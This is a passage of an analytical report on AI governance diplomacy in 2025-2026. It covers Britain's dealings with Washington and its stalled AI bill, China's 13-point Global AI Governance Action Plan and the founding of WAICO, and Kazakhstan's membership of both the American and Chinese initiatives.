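The change supports Downing Street's claim to care about security, but it also suited an American administration that disliked both talk of AI safety and efforts to correct bias. The institute continued its work on dangerous capabilities, and in late 2026 it was still testing OpenAI's newest models, two of which broke its hardest hacking test. There is little sign, in this work at least, of the loss of credibility that Full Fact feared.

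Britain moved closer to Washington in September 2025, when Starmer and Trump signed the Technology Prosperity Deal during Trump's state visit. The deal covered AI, quantum computing and civil nuclear energy, and Fattahi (2025), in *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, valued it at £31 billion. The two governments said the deal was partly meant to shape global standards together, according to *American-British Trade and Technology Partnership* (2025) from PISM, a Polish research institute. In the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), the science director Michael Kratsios also described it as a sale, saying the United States was "exporting its world-class tech stack".

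Britain signed the Pax Silica declaration on 12 December, but by 16 December the United States had suspended the technology deal. British officials said the Americans were pushing for trade concessions outside technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025) mentioned American concerns about food standards and Britain's approach to digital regulation. Fattahi listed the digital concerns as Britain's tax on large digital companies and the Online Safety Act, its law on harmful online content. The British government said the next day that it wanted to resume talks promptly, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025).

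The suspension suggests that Britain did not simply do as Washington wished. Ten months after refusing to sign in Paris, it still had a digital tax and an online content law that the Americans resented, and it had not given way on food. The suspension also shows how little goodwill Britain had earned through its choices on AI. If ministers had hoped that siding with Washington at the summit would protect them in trade disputes, it did not do so for long.

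Joining Pax Silica committed Britain to little. When the Labour MP Liam Byrne asked in January 2026 whether the government would fund the coalition, the Foreign Office replied that it had signed the declaration but that "no financial contribution has been made". In *Pax Silica a vehicle for vassalage*, written for a site on the Labour left, Howell (2026) could find no other reference to the coalition in Parliament. He thought the answer was meant to avoid scrutiny, and critics of the EU's accession made the same complaint. His charge of vassalage goes too far for a non-binding text. Joining also did not require refusing the Paris declaration, since Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia had all signed it before becoming founding signatories of Pax Silica.

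The promised AI law has fared worse than the agreements. The government's first legislative programme, in July 2024, included a commitment to seek "appropriate legislation" on AI (Deniston, Edwards and Bond, *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*). Soon after the Paris summit, Critch and Luke were already describing an indefinite delay. Twycross wrote in July 2025 that the ambition to legislate remained, provided a law fitted "a broader global approach to AI security". But the programme of May 2026 contained no AI bill (Jones, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, 2026). It did include plans to relax existing rules temporarily so that companies could test AI products (Osborne Clarke, *Regulatory Outlook*, 2026).

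Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer as prime minister later in 2026, promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to develop a global code on AI. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Narayan argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop the most advanced language models in Britain. A lawyer quoted by Breese thought this was an overstatement, since developers can license their training material. In October the government announced new defences against AI risks, including better incident response and some changes to legislation (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

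On 6 December 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a franker reason for not regulating the most advanced models. He told the BBC that a British law might mean the country "lost access to the frontier models", and he opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. Reynolds did not say that Washington or any company had threatened to cut Britain off, but the leading models are American, so Britain's dependence on them could deter it from legislating even if no American official asked for anything.

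Others in Britain were less cautious. Blaise Metreweli, head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, had called days earlier for AI to be routinely tested before release. Byrne argued that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, the same principle the EU applied in the AI Act. Britain would be taking a bigger risk than the EU, because its market is much smaller and a company would lose less by leaving.

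## China: the Global AI Governance Action Plan and a new world organisation

China responded to the American doctrine by offering other governments an alternative. The doctrine treated China as the rival to beat, so China never had to decide how far to comply with it. On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its own Action Plan, the World AI Conference in Shanghai adopted a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference and proposed a new intergovernmental body, which became the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

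### China's case for sharing AI

*Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity". On this view, a few countries should not monopolise AI, and those that lead in it should help developing countries to build their own. According to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025), Li also said that AI governance was fragmented, that risks such as deepfakes and false answers from chatbots had caused wide concern, and that countries needed a framework most of them could accept.

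The worry about monopoly has a factual basis. A United Nations scientific panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing. All other countries share the remaining 10 per cent or so, which makes China one of the two countries that hold nearly all of this computing power, though its share is far smaller than that of the United States.

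China's offer of help also matches what governments say they want. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, meaning the training, equipment and institutions a country needs to use AI. Most other groups put safety first.

### The 13 points

The plan's points fall into four groups.

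| Subject | Points | What China calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI | 1, 2, 3, 9 | Wider use in industry, farming, health care and education, with public services in the lead; fewer "technology barriers" |
| Building AI | 4, 5, 6, 7 | Clean power, data centres and computing power; open-source software; shared data; standards for energy and water use |
| Standards and safety | 8, 10 | Technical standards through international bodies; risk assessment, testing and stricter handling of riskier systems |
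| International cooperation | 11, 12, 13 | The UN as "the main channel"; help for developing countries; exchanges among companies and researchers |

Most of the plan is aspirational. A typical sentence opens with "We need to" and doesn't specify a responsible government, a deadline or funding. The most definite commitment is in point 11, where China backs two UN bodies by name, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Both have since started work, but plans for both were already under way when China endorsed them here. UN members had agreed on the Dialogue in principle in 2024, and the Paris declaration, which China signed, had supported both bodies.

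Point 12 has the most practical detail. China encourages leading AI countries to set up joint laboratories, run training programmes, build data sets together and create platforms for recognising one another's safety assessments. It also wants events that match AI suppliers with buyers, a form of export promotion that resembles the American programme for presenting ready-made packages to foreign governments.

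The plan does not mention the United States, but its call to "reduce and remove technology barriers" fits China's long-standing complaint about American chip controls. Point 5 favours the free flow of "non-sensitive technology resources", which would still let every government, including China's, hold back whatever it considers sensitive.

### A reply to Washington or a continuation of older policy

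Parts of the Chinese plan predate the American one, though the timing of its release makes it look like a reply. The American National Standards Institute's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) notes the sequence but also traces the plan to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, highlights two of that initiative's principles in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*: respect for national sovereignty, and AI as a global public good under the UN framework. Both are in the 2025 plan. In 2024 China also proposed a capacity-building plan for developing countries, which covered much of what is now in point 12.

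Chinese officials probably did not write the plan's 13 detailed points in three days. More than 1,000 senior representatives from over 40 countries and international organisations attended the opening in Shanghai, so the organisers must have set the date well before the White House published its own plan. China's drafters had known the general American position since Vance's speech in February and may have sharpened the contrast with it, but the plan's substance would probably have been much the same without Trump.

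WAICO is more plausibly a response to American policy than the plan is. The plan does not mention WAICO, which goes beyond the older Chinese position by being a separate organisation outside the UN system. But China was unhappy with the existing institutions before 2025, and SESEC sees WAICO as the product of years of effort to create an alternative to them.

### From Li's proposal to the agreement of July 2026

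The proposal was vague at first. The foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said the body would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. Xi raised the proposal himself on 1 November 2025 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The United States skipped the leaders' meeting at that summit, and Tanner and colleagues think its absence helped Xi present China as the champion of multilateral cooperation on AI.

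Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

Under the agreement a Council takes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC. The Council may create working groups and subsidiary bodies, and it may admit non-member states and other intergovernmental organisations as observers. Any state can become a member. SESEC lists three priorities:

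- building capacity, through training, joint research and exchanges on policy;
- matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encouraging open-source projects;
- supporting the UN's work on AI and development.

RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) has a different emphasis. It lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open source. The RCC is a regional body for communications authorities, and it counted six of its members among WAICO's founders.

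After the agreement was signed, China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify it, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). Treaties among many countries usually need several ratifications before they take effect, so the WAICO agreement was probably not yet in force. Guo also spoke of continuing the preparations and turning WAICO into a working body.

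### Who joined

Eight more countries (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). This brought the total to 37. By 9 November, Guo was counting 38 founding members, including the countries that signed after the ceremony.

SESEC places 16 of the first 37 signatories in Asia, including Russia, Indonesia, Malaysia and Pakistan. Another 13 are African, including Algeria, Ethiopia, Kenya and South Africa. Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela and Dominica joined from Latin America and the Caribbean, and Belarus, Serbia and Georgia from Europe. No G7 or EU country is on the list. Neither is India, which hosted the New Delhi summit five months before the signing and itself wants to speak for developing countries.

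A Chinese research centre estimated that the 37 members have nearly half of the world's land and people. The figure seems generous, and China, Russia and Brazil account for much of it. But the membership extends beyond governments hostile to Washington. Brazil and Kenya were partner countries at the French-hosted G7 summit in June 2026. Kazakhstan and Togo sit with executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon on a commission set up around the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.

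### An alternative or a channel for Chinese influence

Two guests gave the launch some weight. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan spoke at the conference the next day. Tokayev said that "no country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence", which is close to China's own argument. Guterres's attendance is weaker evidence of support. Ten days earlier, at a UN meeting in Geneva, he had called for a global system of AI governance, so he had good reason to attend the launch of a body that promised to help the UN. The Chinese account of the ceremony mentions that he was there but not that he endorsed the new body.

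Arindrajit Basu, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, objected that WAICO's functions are unclear. The agreement only partly clarifies them. It provides a structure and broad tasks, but descriptions of those tasks differ. Ma mentioned guidelines first, while RCC lists technical standards first and SESEC lists training first. Doing all of these well would require a large staff and a lot of money.

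There is little sign of either so far. The ministry's announcement of the agreement includes no budget. At the conference, Xi pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over the next five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The pledge is concrete, but it comes to 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world, and China made it as a country, not through WAICO. The plan for AI cooperation also came from the Chinese government, not WAICO. According to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), China's economic planning agency issued the plan with other departments, and it covers eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development.

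American spending on Pax Silica is also modest, though easier to identify. In July 2026 the State Department invited bids for three agreements, worth between $1 million and $50 million each, for a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals. The system will start as a pilot with Panama's ports and customs.

Any Chinese influence through WAICO would probably come more from standards and training than from votes. If a country's officials train in China and its systems follow standards written under Chinese leadership, Chinese products will usually be the easiest to add later. The White House plan applies the same reasoning to American standards. SESEC notes that most WAICO members have limited technical capabilities, which would make it hard for them to contest a Chinese draft. SESEC also compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and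 leaves open whether members will have a real say or end up adopting Chinese-led standards.

Members can benefit from the offer as well as China. Joining does not require them to give up American technology, and the emphasis on sovereignty suits governments that want advice on AI but not instructions on how to regulate it. WAICO may also outlast the UN Dialogue, the forum it claims to support, because the Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

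For now, though, WAICO is mainly a diplomatic alternative. It gives governments outside the rich world another place to discuss rules and ask for training, and it gives China the leading position there. It does not yet offer substitutes for American chips or models. Chinese companies may offer them in some areas, but they can sell abroad without WAICO.

### Kazakhstan in both camps

Kazakhstan has taken up both the American and Chinese offers. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June 2026 and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai about three weeks later. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published in October by RUSI, a London defence think tank, found that Kazakhstan was still the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories that also belonged to WAICO.

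Kazakhstan has an economic reason to want AI help from any source. Oil makes up about half of its exports, and the government hopes AI will make the state more efficient and become an export industry, but the country cannot make the core technology itself. The government created an AI ministry in 2025, and the country's AI law came into force in January 2026.

The most important parts come from the United States. Both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200 chips, and the first opened late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. Firebird, an American developer that works with Nvidia, is a partner in a planned $10 billion data centre complex in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz. The minister says the complex will hold 100,000 graphics chips. The two main Kazakh-language models build on models that Meta published, and Google has agreed to run a cloud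 site in the capital, Astana. Chinese companies also supply parts of several layers, but RUSI says the full extent is harder to establish.

Kazakhstan's visible gain in Shanghai was diplomatic standing. Tokayev sat beside Xi, opened his speech in Mandarin and spoke second, before two prime ministers and Guterres. WAICO also gives his government a seat in a body whose members may write standards. Neither the standing nor the seat would replace the chips if Washington withheld a licence, so Kazakhstan's two memberships are far from equal in practical value.

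In August 2026 American officials drafted a letter telling partners to choose between the American and Chinese initiatives. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," it read. It is unclear whether Washington sent it. The warning applied to Kazakhstan more directly than to any other country, and export licences gave the United States an obvious way to enforce it.

Yet Kazakhstan remained in both bodies in late October. On 2 October its national telecoms company, Kazakhtelecom, had signed another preliminary agreement with Firebird's local business to build a data centre, and Madiyev plans to bring 186 megawatts of capacity into use in 2027. The United States had not yet visibly punished Kazakhstan for belonging to both bodies. It would have reason to hesitate, because the doctrine is meant to achieve sales like that of 100,000 American chips in Central Asia, and blocking this one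 would give Kazakhstan a reason to buy more from China.

### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

China hosted the 2026 APEC summit, a year after Xi had promoted WAICO at the previous one. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told the other leaders that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI, as Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026) reported in the Associated Press story *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*. He also acknowledged AI's risks and said that they needed careful management, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

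Xi urged the leaders to keep trade and technology development open. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), he also called for China and the United States to coordinate in preventing AI security risks and to keep the technology under human control. In the same account, Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. This makes the two men sound closer than the headlines did, but the ministry described no specific agreed safety mechanism.

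Xi appealed for openness, but earlier that week Washington had tightened its limits on remote access to advanced technology. Experts told the Associated Press that this closed a major loophole, which had given users access to billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's best AI chips.

Xi asked for the US and Chinese governments to coordinate on safety directly, not through WAICO, of which the United States is not a member. This is practical because the two countries dominate AI computing power, but it fits less well with China's argument that AI should not be in the hands of a few.
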